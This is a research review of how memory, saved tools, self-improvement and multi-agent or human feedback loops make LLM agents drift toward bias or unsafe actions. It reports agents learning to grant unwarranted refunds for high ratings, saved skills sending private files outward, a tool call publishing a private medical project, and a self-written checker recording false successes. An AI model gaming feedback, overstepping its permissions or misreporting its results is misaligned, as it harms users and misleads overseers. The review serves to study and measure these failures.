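*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* measured how the order of search results, a record of earlier work, and a suggested answer each affect a search. Ten models answered questions about small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents. They could search and open documents, with a limit of 3 to 12 tool calls per question.

In the first test, one search result supported the right answer, one supported a wrong answer and one was neutral. Moving the result that supported the wrong answer to the top made nine of the ten models adopt that answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The finding for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, was unreliable because of missing responses. When the models received the full text of all the evidence at once, its order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten.

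Order therefore seems to matter more when an agent has to choose what to open, although the two tests also differed in how much evidence the models saw. When the misleading result was on top, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one. In the 142 trials where it didn't open that document, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time. But MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even when it had opened the document supporting the right one.

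After ten unproductive steps, eight of the nine models tested switched to a better strategy in roughly 83% to 100% of runs, while Qwen3-Next rarely changed strategy. Attributing the earlier work to another assistant made no detectable difference, so the content of the record seems to matter more than whose work it is.

In the third test, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six models. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found opposing evidence much less often than they did without the suggestion. Claude Haiku 4.5 found and opened that evidence about as often as before, but still gave more wrong answers. An instruction to look for opposing evidence raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5, but lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5.

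The models may have been deferring to the user. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models wrote their own hypothesis before searching, which is closer to what a planning agent does.

### When memory contradicts the page

In *The Compliance Trap*, web-browsing agents received a note with plausible advice that was wrong for the task, while the web page showed the real options. On 77 tasks, the five models followed the wrong note at the first step in 63% to 72% of runs. When Qwen3.5-27B followed it, the model succeeded in 23.5% of runs, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without a note. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 27.8% and 46.3%. The three weaker models had smaller drops in success rate, which chance could explain.

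The paper reports how often two Qwen models returned to the route they would have taken without a note, after leaving it. They did so in only 7% to 15% of runs with a wrong note, compared with 27% to 42% with a helpful one. The original route often failed too, so returning to it did not guarantee success.

The researchers had chosen the 77 tasks because notes affected their outcomes, so they also built 231 longer tasks without selecting them this way. Wrong notes lowered success on these longer tasks by 9.5 to 26 points, while helpful notes raised it by 25 to 31.

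The paper argues that wrong notes do more damage on longer tasks. They had no consistent effect on tasks of about 3 steps, but did clear harm at about 7. From 7 steps to 15, however, the harm barely changed for two of the three models compared, and the tasks differed in more than length. The evidence that repetition matters is better, since showing Qwen3.5-27B the wrong note at every step did significantly more harm than showing it only at the start.

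A warning to verify before acting removed 17.2 of the 21.2 points of harm for this model on the longer tasks, but it also removed 11.0 of the 30.7 points that helpful notes added. The agent did better when it tried each task without memory first and retried with a helpful note only after a failure. It succeeded on 50.6% of the 77 tasks this way, compared with 41.6% when it always had the note. This method depends on knowing that the first attempt failed, so it would do little for an agent that marks nearly every paper order a success.

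### Acting without making progress

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "belief trapping", in which an agent keeps acting but gets no closer to its goal. The agent may repeat an ineffective action, cycle through the same few states or collect information that doesn't help.

Their system keeps an explicit record of what the agent believes about its surroundings and what it still has to find out or do. A second call to the same model checks each update against the evidence and looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed. If progress stalls, the system adds instructions that fit the problem, such as a ban on an action the agent keeps repeating.

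On 103 cases of software faults, the system detected trapping in 74% of runs with Kimi-K3 and 53% with GLM-5.3. Kimi-K3 still diagnosed slightly more cases correctly, so trapping doesn't always ruin the result. With Qwen3.7-Plus, results were as follows:

| Version of the agent | Cases diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain history of the task | 24.3% |
| Full system | 38.8% |
| Full system without consistency checks | 31.1% |
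| Full system without trap detection and recovery | 34.0% |

The full system used about five times as many tokens as the plain history. These figures are for final success, so they don't show what share of trapped runs recovered.

*DeepRewind* (2026) instead tracks which claims and plans depend on each early commitment, so that a research agent can undo them together when evidence contradicts that commitment. If the purchasing agent worked this way and learned that Alder was not the required supplier, it would also reverse its decision to skip Birch's page.

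### Tool settings that come from irrelevant memories

An agent can pick the right tool and still use it badly. Suppose an employee once mentioned that they always book the cheapest flights, and the agent stored this. When the employee later needs paper by Friday, the agent selects economy delivery and the boxes arrive on Monday.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 105 professional tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and marketing. Eight models did each task five times with no memories of the user's preferences, five times with neutral memories of everyday life, and five times with memories that revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift. Neither set of memories was relevant to the task. The researchers counted how many important settings moved from their no-memory value to a worse one.

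Of these settings, 38% to 83% got worse with memories of a trait, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The neutral memories show the effect of having any memories in the prompt.

These are worst-case figures, because the researchers refined each scenario over several attempts to make the effect as large as possible. Part of the effect also came from shared words, as when a memory about flying "economy" matches the name of a setting. After the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove such overlaps, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

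Real tools have vulnerable settings too. An automated scan flagged 10% of 6,062 public tools. The researchers induced the effect in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one case, the model made a private medical software project public.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory in these scenarios, but in a harder test it discarded 39% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

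The paper calls this effect "tool-drift", but each test involved a single tool call, so the results show a skew and not a lasting change. The skew could become lasting if the agent stored the call as a successful episode and copied it later.

### Tools that agents write for themselves

Some agents write their own tools. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a script that sorts offers by price and returns the first one. When prices are equal, the script keeps the catalogue's alphabetical order, so it returns Alder in 100% of ties, compared with 52% when the model chose alone. The skew has jumped from 2 points to 50 without any feedback, and it now affects every agent that uses the script. However, anyone can find and fix this skew by reading the script, which they can't do with a preference inside a model.

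In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how flaws in the tools an agent saves carry over to later tasks. In each of 25 cases, the agent first did a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and could save a tool for doing it. It then got a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to write files outside the folder it was unpacked into.

Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5% of all second tasks, the saved tool was flawed, and in 31.0% the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. An agent writing a new tool might have made the same mistakes, so these figures don't isolate the effect of reuse.

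Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, isolated this effect better by deleting everything between tasks except the library of saved skills. They also introduced the harmful behavior deliberately. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and has the agent save it as the standard method. Much later, a harmless request for the standard scripts leads the agent to send the files again.

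All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm by using them in a new session. In one agent, checking skills at both saving and retrieval cut the harm rate from 21.3% to 4.0%.

Skill libraries can also develop defects without an attacker. *SkillOps* (2026) describes "skill technical debt", defects that may not break any single skill but cause problems when an agent later retrieves or combines skills.

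### Four routes to misevolution

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads an agent to unintended or harmful behavior. Besides tools, they studied changes to an agent's model, memory and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In tests of the model route, every model that had trained on tasks it set itself became less safe. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own tasks.

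An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarized strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and saved them as memory. It refused far fewer harmful requests when these strategies were in its prompt. Part of the drop may have come from adding text to the prompt, regardless of what the text said.

A program spent 20 rounds searching for a better workflow for writing code. It settled on three independent attempts followed by a step that combined them into one answer. That last step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which could also be the most harmful one, even though the workflow looks harmless.

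| Route | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The repairs were short instructions. One told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and the other told the combining step to pay attention to safety. Both helped, but neither came close to restoring the original behavior.

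A similar instruction worked better against downloaded tools. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the projects without an instruction to assess their safety, and 69.0% with one. For tools that agents make themselves, the researchers recommended an automatic scan and a second check before reuse, but did not test either.

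They mostly measured harmful behavior, so their numbers are of little use for estimating the size of a skew between two acceptable suppliers. They also list the amplification of social biases among the effects they did not study.

### The same tests on newer models

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In the customer service cases, an agent could learn that refunds bring high ratings. With these histories in memory, leading models often took the shortcut in a new case where it was wrong, which they never did without memory. A reminder that memories were only references reduced the average rate of these errors from 71.8% to 51.4%.

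Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated this test on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). The two papers share several authors, so the replication is not fully independent. In customer service, ten of the models took the shortcut in 90% to 100% of cases, up from 0% to 10% without memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took it in any of the four fields.

Reminders had uneven effects. In sales, a reminder reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 100% to 0% but raised Kimi K2's from 80% to 100%. In customer service, GPT-5.2 stayed at 100% with a reminder. Each field had only ten cases, so a single case changes a rate by 10 percentage points.

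In the test of self-made tools, 24% to 56% of cases ended unsafely. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 0% before the agents could save tools, but that result was almost guaranteed because they counted only unsafe reuse of a saved tool. A reminder lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 56% to 16% but raised Kimi K2's from 40% to 52%.

Self-modification can also make agents safer. In one study, researchers let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tested the models with 30 attacks. The attack success rate fell for all four, from 53% to 33% for the weakest model. Many of the site's popular posts were about security, so the agents had probably learned caution from them.

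### When actions change the evidence

Most of these tests stopped once the agent had acted. In real use, the agent's actions also change what it observes next. Luo and colleagues point out that this can make its earlier conclusions outdated.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders from Alder, declines Birch's quote by email and adds Alder to the company's file of preferred suppliers. A week later, Birch's quote has expired, and the warehouse has a new delivery record for Alder but none for Birch, which is an example of selective feedback.

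All of this is accurate, but the agent caused it. It looks like outside evidence because it comes from the company's systems, and clearing the agent's memory would leave it in place. The agent would need a log of who changed the file to distinguish the company's policy from its own earlier edit.

### What happened over repeated rounds

Only a few experiments followed an agent long enough to see changes build up. Shao and colleagues tested two models' safety every 10 steps during 200 steps of self-training and found that it declined gradually. They also followed a customer service agent through 100 rounds with simulated customers. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings. The rating measured whether the customer was pleased,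 which the refund had helped to bring about. This is a single example with ten test questions per check, so it can't show how often one event has such an effect.

Abilities can also decline over repeated rounds. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), an agent that kept revising its skills for new subjects got steadily worse at algebra, which it had learned earlier. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) notes that later revisions can also miss a fault an earlier one introduced.

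Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, came closest to measuring the memory loop itself. Their agents began with a mix of correct and misleading memories, and stored their own responses after each of three rounds. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticized safe but inconvenient answers. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe responses:

| Type of task and feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
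|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 84.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 85.0% | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Tool use, no feedback | 75.9% | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| Tool use, biased feedback | 73.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% |

When the agent gave advice, storing its own answers did not make it less safe unless a user rewarded the wrong ones. When it used tools, its rate of unsafe responses rose even without that feedback. But each round had different questions, so the later questions may have been harder. Comparing runs with and without feedback avoids this problem. By the third round, feedback had added 8 points to the unsafe rate for advice and about 10 for tool use.

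Tool use was also harder to repair. Giving Qwen3-235B safety instructions and a tool for correcting its memories lowered its unsafe rate in the third round from 76.9% to 16.7% for advice, but only from 83.1% to 70.0% for tool use.

Three rounds are too few to estimate a loop gain. With biased feedback, DeepSeek's rate for tool use rose by 19 points between the first two rounds and by 1 point after that. The loop may have been settling, or the rate may have been unable to rise much further because it had already reached 94%.

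## Bias against groups, and loops through other agents and people

When an agent scores people for loans or jobs, a feedback loop can turn a small skew against a group into many wrong refusals.

### When past scores become precedent

Suppose a bank's agent scores loan applicants from 0 to 100. Two groups are equally creditworthy, but the agent gives one an average score of 71 and the other 69. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the bank lends to anyone above 80, it approves 184 of every 1,000 applicants from the favored group and 136 from the other. The 2-point gap in scores has this large an effect on approvals because only high scorers get a loan.

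Now the bank lets the agent look up similar past applicants and their scores. If the agent averages those scores with its own judgment, the gap stays at 2 points because both contain the same gap. But if the agent starts from the old scores and adjusts them using its own judgment, it counts the gap twice. If half the old gap carries over each round, the loop gain is 0.5 and the gap settles at 4 points. The bank then approves 212 applicants per 1,000 from one group and 115 per 1,000 from the other, so the favored group is almost twice as likely to get a loan.

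An agent that consistently follows a skewed record will repeat the skew, even though treating like cases alike is normally fair and a bank has good reasons to want consistent decisions. A larger record doesn't help, because a skew doesn't average out.

Deleting names from the record may not be enough either. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of job applicants' résumés, changing only the applicant's name. The summaries almost never mentioned the name, and their factual content stayed largely the same. But the sentence about how well the applicant suited the job varied slightly with the name, mostly in rare, extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made the decisions less stable but didn't consistently favor any group.

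### A hundred turns with prejudiced users

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, tested whether group bias grows as an agent's memory fills. They wrote 3,776 decision scenarios covering nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, age, religion and income. Each scenario asked for a score from 0 to 100, such as a salary percentile, and had several versions that differed only in the person's group.

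For each kind of bias, the researchers calculated every group's average score, then took the standard deviation of those averages:

spread = √(average of (group's average score − overall average)²)

For example, before any conversations, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave equally qualified people average salary scores of 56.2 if they were Asian, 51.5 if White, 42.3 if Hispanic and 39.0 if Black. The overall average is 47.3 and the spread (standard deviation) is 6.9. With only two groups, the gap between them is twice the spread. The spread doesn't show which group benefits.

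Six models, each tested with three memory systems, then talked for 100 turns with a simulated user who asked exam questions. Another model rewrote up to 30% of the questions so that the user revealed a prejudice, for instance by complaining that an older colleague was too set in their ways to learn a new tool. The memory system stored these exchanges. Every 20 turns, the researchers tested the agent on the scenarios, letting it read its memory but not add to it.

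The table shows how much the spread rose by turn 80, when 30% of the questions contained a prejudice:

| Memory system | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 with auditor | Claude Haiku 3 | Claude Haiku 3 with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 5.65 | 2.55 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| LangMem | 2.31 | 1.05 | 2.43 | 1.10 |
| Letta | 1.72 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With Mem0, DeepSeek-V3.1's spread rose by 5.65, almost eight times as much as Claude Haiku 3's. DeepSeek's group averages imply a starting spread of about 7.2 across the nine kinds of bias, so this rise is substantial. Ma and colleagues conclude that closed commercial models are generally more stable than models with downloadable weights. But with LangMem, Claude's spread rose slightly more than DeepSeek's, so the result also depends on the memory system. The small model Llama-3.2-3B was less affected by the bias than larger open models, perhaps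 because it makes less use of its input.

Prejudice against one group also affected scores for others. When the user expressed only one kind of prejudice, the spread in scores increased in 70% of the comparisons involving a different kind, compared with about 50% expected if the changes were random. Prejudice against older workers was an exception and often reduced the other spreads. The researchers suggest that ageist remarks made the agent focus on efficiency and pay less attention to traits such as religion.

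### What the loop adds on its own

In this experiment, the prejudice came from the simulated users. The researchers switched off storage during each test, so the agent's scores for people never entered its memory. The results are good evidence that biased memories can affect later decisions, but they don't show whether the agent's own biased decisions would make its next ones worse.

Ma and colleagues also ran conversations in which the user expressed no prejudice. They plot these results without giving numbers, and their conclusions focus on the conversations with prejudice. A rise in bias in the unprejudiced conversations would show only the effect of storing ordinary questions and answers. To estimate the loop gain for group bias, an experiment would have to store the agent's scores and let it consult them when scoring the next applicants.

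### Labeling biased memories

The auditor in the table is a separate model with no memory of its own. It checks a stored exchange for bias. If it finds any, it attaches a warning that names the type of bias and which way that bias might push a decision. The agent then reads the warning together with the memory.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the auditor, this reduced the rise in spread by 43% to 55%. A fixed instruction to ignore stereotypes had less effect. With LangMem, the instruction reduced the rise by 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude. One reason is that it sometimes made the agent favor marginalized groups too strongly, which also increases the spread.

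The auditor has to be able to recognize the bias. When Llama-3.2-3B was the auditor, the effect ranged from a 31% reduction to an 11% increase. This helps explain why labels had mixed results in the earlier experiment with false company facts. Those labels gave only the source of a record, while a good auditor identifies what is wrong with it. But a memory containing an ordinary low score, with no prejudiced remark, would give the auditor much less to find, and it might have to compare many applicants to see a pattern.

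### When other agents cancel an error

Using several agents can reduce errors if the errors are independent. Suppose nine agents score the same applicant, each with a typical random error of 6 points. The average of their scores has a typical error of 2 points. But if all nine are copies of one model that marks the applicant's group down by 2 points, their average is also 2 points too low, because averaging cancels skews only when they are in different directions.

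Voting can even enlarge a shared skew, because it removes much of the randomness in the individual choices but keeps the skew. If nine copies of the purchasing agent vote on each order, and each independently chooses Alder 52% of the time, the majority picks Alder about 55% of the time. With 101 copies, it picks Alder about 66% of the time.

Agents that read each other's decisions can also develop a preference that none of them had at the start. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that groups of interacting agents settled on shared conventions and could become strongly biased as a group even when the individual agents showed no bias. This resembles the lock-in of a single agent's memory, except that the early choices influence other agents.

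A shared memory store has a similar effect. If ten purchasing agents use one store, a few early orders from Alder can influence all ten. Clearing one agent's private notes would leave the records of those orders in the shared store. And if all ten agents recommend Alder after reading the same records, their recommendations aren't independent.

### Chains of agents with the same model

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested chains of four copies of the same model on 70 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive a kidney transplant. Each scenario had three candidates of different ages, genders and races. Each agent divided 100% among the candidates and gave a reason, which later agents in the chain read.

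The researchers scored each division with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. In their calculation, an even split scores 0, a split of 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.267, and giving everything to one candidate scores 0.667.

When all four agents had the same instructions, the average score rose from the first agent to the fourth for seven of the eight models, by between 22% and 65%. For DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 0.133 to 0.186. But for Gemini 1.5 Pro, it fell from 0.149 to 0.119, so the paper's claim that chains consistently amplify bias is too strong. For four of the seven models whose scores rose, most of the increase came between the first two agents. This looks more like a skew that levels off than one that keeps growing, though four agents are too few to be sure.

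The increase was also larger when agents read all the earlier reasons than when they read only the latest. An agent told to reflect critically on the earlier answers reduced the unevenness for some models, but the last agent often undid this. With DeepSeek-V3, the score fell from 0.147 to 0.091 after the critical review, then rose to 0.148 when another agent summarized the discussion.

Combining two models didn't prevent amplification either. In a more densely connected system, the score after four rounds was 2.04 times its starting value with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 times with both.

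In one example about work visas, the researchers added the claim that young people often make innovative achievements. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro agent gave the 40-year-old applicant 60%, compared with 40% without the claim. The second agent raised this to 70%, and the last two kept it there. A true but irrelevant statement could enter an agent's memory as easily as an openly prejudiced one.

These results probably overstate how much unfairness chains create. The prompts told the agents to consider age, race and gender, and the measure used, the Gini coefficient, counts any uneven split as bias. A rise in the coefficient alone doesn't show discrimination, because a younger patient may have a medically valid claim to a kidney, and the coefficient also rises if later agents become more confident. DeepSeek-V3's chains did favor younger people, women and Black people overall.

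### Debates between different models

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had agents predict whether people earned more than $50,000 or were likely to default on a loan, and could compare these predictions with the correct answers. Each system had three different models, which discussed a case until they agreed, for up to five rounds. The researchers tested 12 systems on the income data and 8 on the loan data.

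The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women for three of the income systems. Each system used two forms of discussion:

| Models | Each model alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8 and 11.5 points | 13.3 and 13.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8 and 10.9 points | 9.2 and 7.7 points |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8 and 8.0 points | 8.0 and 9.9 points |

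The first system was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than all of them. In the third, discussion reduced the gap to well below Grok 4's. The income test included only 488 people, so differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

Across all the systems, discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly. The median change from a single member's gap was a reduction of 3% on the income data and 8% on the loan data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% and 45% respectively. Some other measures of bias increased about tenfold in extreme cases. Such ratios can exaggerate the problem, because a small absolute increase produces a large ratio if a model's own gap was close to zero.

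The median result is evidence against the idea that groups of agents generally amplify bias. Each discussion mixed different models, so some of their errors may have cancelled out, while each of Li and colleagues' chains used a single model. The two papers also measured different things. Madigan and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because the agents' individual scores did not predict its behavior.

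### How the shape of a network matters

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, tested how far a single biased answer spreads. They connected five copies of a model in different ways. In a chain, each agent read only the answer of the one before it, and the last agent made the decision. A cycle was a chain whose last agent reported back to the first. In a star, a central agent exchanged answers with the other four and made the final decision. In a mesh and a fully connected network, the agents decided independently, read the answers of others (three in the mesh, all four in the fully connected network), and then voted.

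The agents predicted income, reoffending and hospital readmission. For selected agents, the researchers replaced the answer with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and added an openly sexist reason. They measured how much this changed the gap between men and women in the share of true cases the system correctly identified.

The largest changes were 70 percentage points in the chain and 61 in the cycle, both with the small model Qwen3-8B. In the fully connected network, the largest change was 25 points, and it occurred only when four of the five agents gave the biased answer. With one to three biased agents, the fully connected and mesh networks changed little. In the star, a biased central agent changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions, while one to three biased outer agents had almost no effect on the center.

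In the chain, the effect generally weakened from one agent to the next, and a biased answer did more damage when it came close to the final decision. This pattern suggests a gain below 1 and fits Li and colleagues' finding that amplification was weaker when agents saw only the latest reason.

Many of the effects were close to zero. Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5-35B showed little change in fairness in most networks, and letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering reduced the changes, especially in the chain and cycle. Gemma-4-26B often moved away from the sexist answer in those two networks. Some models also changed many decisions between runs even when nothing had been planted. To check whether the sexist content mattered, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B random answers instead. This changed many decisions but pushed them only weakly in the biased direction.

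Individual decisions can also change while a fairness measure stays nearly the same. In one chain, a biased answer flipped up to 20% of Gemma-4-12B's final decisions, but the gap between men and women hardly changed because the flips largely offset each other.

An agent's written reasons also do not always show why it made a decision. Some Qwen3-8B agents rejected gender as a reason but still changed their answer in the biased direction, treating a woman's education or investment income as insufficient when they had previously considered it enough. If an agent stored such a case, an auditor looking for prejudiced remarks would probably miss it.

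The planted answers were much more openly biased than most real ones. The networks also kept no memory between cases, so the experiment shows how a skew spreads within one decision but not whether it grows over many.

### People who take on an AI system's bias

People can also be part of the loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad than happy on average, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

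The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new faces. The network amplified the skew because people's judgments were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point skew, its skew was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same skew, it answered "sad" every time, because the more common label is always the best guess when the faces give no clue to the label.

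The same thing could happen if the company retrained the purchasing agent on its logs. If 52% of otherwise identical orders went to Alder, a model that always gives its most likely answer would choose Alder every time.

Another 50 people, who had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time beforehand, then worked with the biased network. On each of 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Their initial answers became more biased, rising from 50.7% "sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

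The original group's 3.1-point skew became an 11.4-point skew in new people, 3.7 times as large. The experiment covered only one trip around the loop, with no other network trained on the new answers, so it can't show that the loop gain stays far above 1. People who worked without AI also corrected themselves, and the original group's share of "sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% afterward. The researchers didn't test how long the acquired bias lasted.

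When people worked with another person's answers instead, their bias did not increase significantly. Both the answers and whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or a person affected how often people changed their minds. When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 17% when they thought the AI was a person. When another person disagreed with them, they changed it 11% of the time.

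In a test with moving dots, participants estimated what share moved to the right. An algorithm that overestimated this by about 25 percentage points shifted their estimates by only about 2 points at first, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up experiment. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but both algorithms had influenced them about equally.

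The effect also occurred with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed White men. After seeing such pictures, participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

### How approvals enter the agent's record

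Companies often have a person approve an agent's decisions, and the agent may store each approval as evidence that it chose well. The review can be valuable if the person notices something the agent missed. But if the agent's proposal influenced the person, the approval partly reflects the agent's own judgment.

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes Alder for 60% of orders. A manager with no preference between the suppliers would independently agree with half of the proposals. If the manager accepts the agent's choice in a third of the disagreements, much as the participants did, the agent's record will show approval for 67% of its proposals, and Alder will get 53% of the orders. About a third of the agent's 10-point skew then returns to the memory store, marked as approved by a person.

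If the manager clicks "approve" on every proposal, the whole skew returns. Approvals become more informative if the company has the manager choose a supplier before seeing the proposal and stores that choice separately. But the participants in the face experiment also answered first on every trial, and their answers still became biased. The company would therefore need some choices from people who don't normally work with the agent, as well as results that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as delivery times.

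## Tests that show whether past decisions shift new ones

An agent can drift without its results getting worse. If Alder and Birch each deliver 93% of orders on time, the company's on-time rate is 93% whether Alder gets 52% or 90% of the orders. Wang (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agent Runs Like a Gas*, also found failures that the average score didn't show, using a small simulator of an agent that revises its own skills. When the two most valuable skills came to depend on each other, 63 runs crashed, compared with none in the control. The average score didn't change because the agent retrieved other skills instead.

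The agent's own log isn't a reliable guide either. It has no delivery times for orders that Birch never received, and the successes it records may be false. *SEAR* (2026) describes a robot-control agent that wrote a program to check whether it had placed an object correctly. The agent tuned the program on 16 attempts, only three of which failed, and in those three nothing had moved. Later, 91% of the 699 successes the program reported were false. The agent saved the faulty verdict in memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

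Five tests can reveal what success rates and logs miss. Suppose the company tries them on its purchasing agent in June.

### The same cases every month

The company writes 2,500 paper requests with invented offers in which Alder and Birch tie on price and delivery. Each month, it gives these requests to a copy of the agent that can read the memory store but can't change it, counts how often the copy picks Alder, and then discards the copy. Alder's share rose from 52% in January to 58% in June. With 2,500 cases, chance typically moves each figure by about 1 point. The requests never change, so the rise can't come from a change in what employees order.

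Retrieval can change an agent's memory even when a test blocks new episodes. In *Generative Agents*, such a test would still have reset the recency clocks of the items it retrieved. When Wang and colleagues tested their agents between learning rounds, they also froze the retrieval records, the maintenance scores and the decisions about what to delete. Ma and colleagues used a similar read-only test in their study of group bias.

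The test cases also have to stay out of any process that improves the agent. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) studied systems that revise an agent over many rounds and use test scores to choose which revisions to keep. These choices were about as good as chance, and most of the improvement in the systems' own scores disappeared when the researchers re-evaluated the agents independently.

The test can't show what caused a rise from 52% to 58%. The memory store has grown since January, but the company may also have changed the model or its instructions. The test can also miss some drift. Because the offers are fixed, it can't detect whether the agent has made Alder faster by sending it more orders. And if the invented requests don't resemble real ones, the agent may retrieve different episodes than it would in real use.

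### Pairs that differ in one detail

In a matched pair, two cases are identical except for one feature that shouldn't matter. Ma and colleagues built their group-bias scenarios this way, and Nakayashiki varied only the luck of an earlier result. The company can repeat each request with the catalogue reversed, so that Birch comes first:

| Catalogue order | Alder's share in January | Alder's share in June |
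|---|---|---|
| Alder first | 52% | 58% |
| Birch first | 48% | 54% |

Averaging the two rows removes the effect of position. The average was 50% in January, so the whole skew came from Alder's position in the list. In June the average is 56%. Position still adds 2 points when Alder is first, but Alder's name now adds another 6 points wherever it appears. Shuffling the catalogue would at first remove only the 2 points due to position.

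Some pairs will disagree by chance, because an agent can give different answers to the same request. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, ran committees of five agents through commercial services and found that repeated runs differed even with the randomness setting at zero. The company should therefore include some identical pairs to measure how often the agent's choice changes by chance.

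Matched pairs can detect only the effects of features that somebody thought to vary. Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions, for example if the agent prefers Alder for urgent orders and Birch for the rest. A supplier's name can be relevant to the decision if Alder really has a better delivery record.

### Full, empty and neutral memory

To find out whether memory causes the extra 6 points, the company runs the 2,500 requests, with Alder listed first, under three conditions:

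| Memory store | Alder's share |
|---|---|
| Full, as it is in June | 58% |
| Empty | 52% |
| Neutral | 52% |

The neutral store holds about as much text as the full one, but its records concern something unrelated, such as orders for office plants from other suppliers. A difference between neutral and empty would show the effect of extra text in the prompt. The 6-point difference between full and neutral shows the effect of what the memories contain.

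Dabas and colleagues matched their neutral memories to the biased ones in structure, format, length and level of detail. They also varied the share of biased memories and found that even a small share could produce nearly the full effect. So if the company deleted half of its Alder records and the agent's choices stayed the same, memory could still be the cause.

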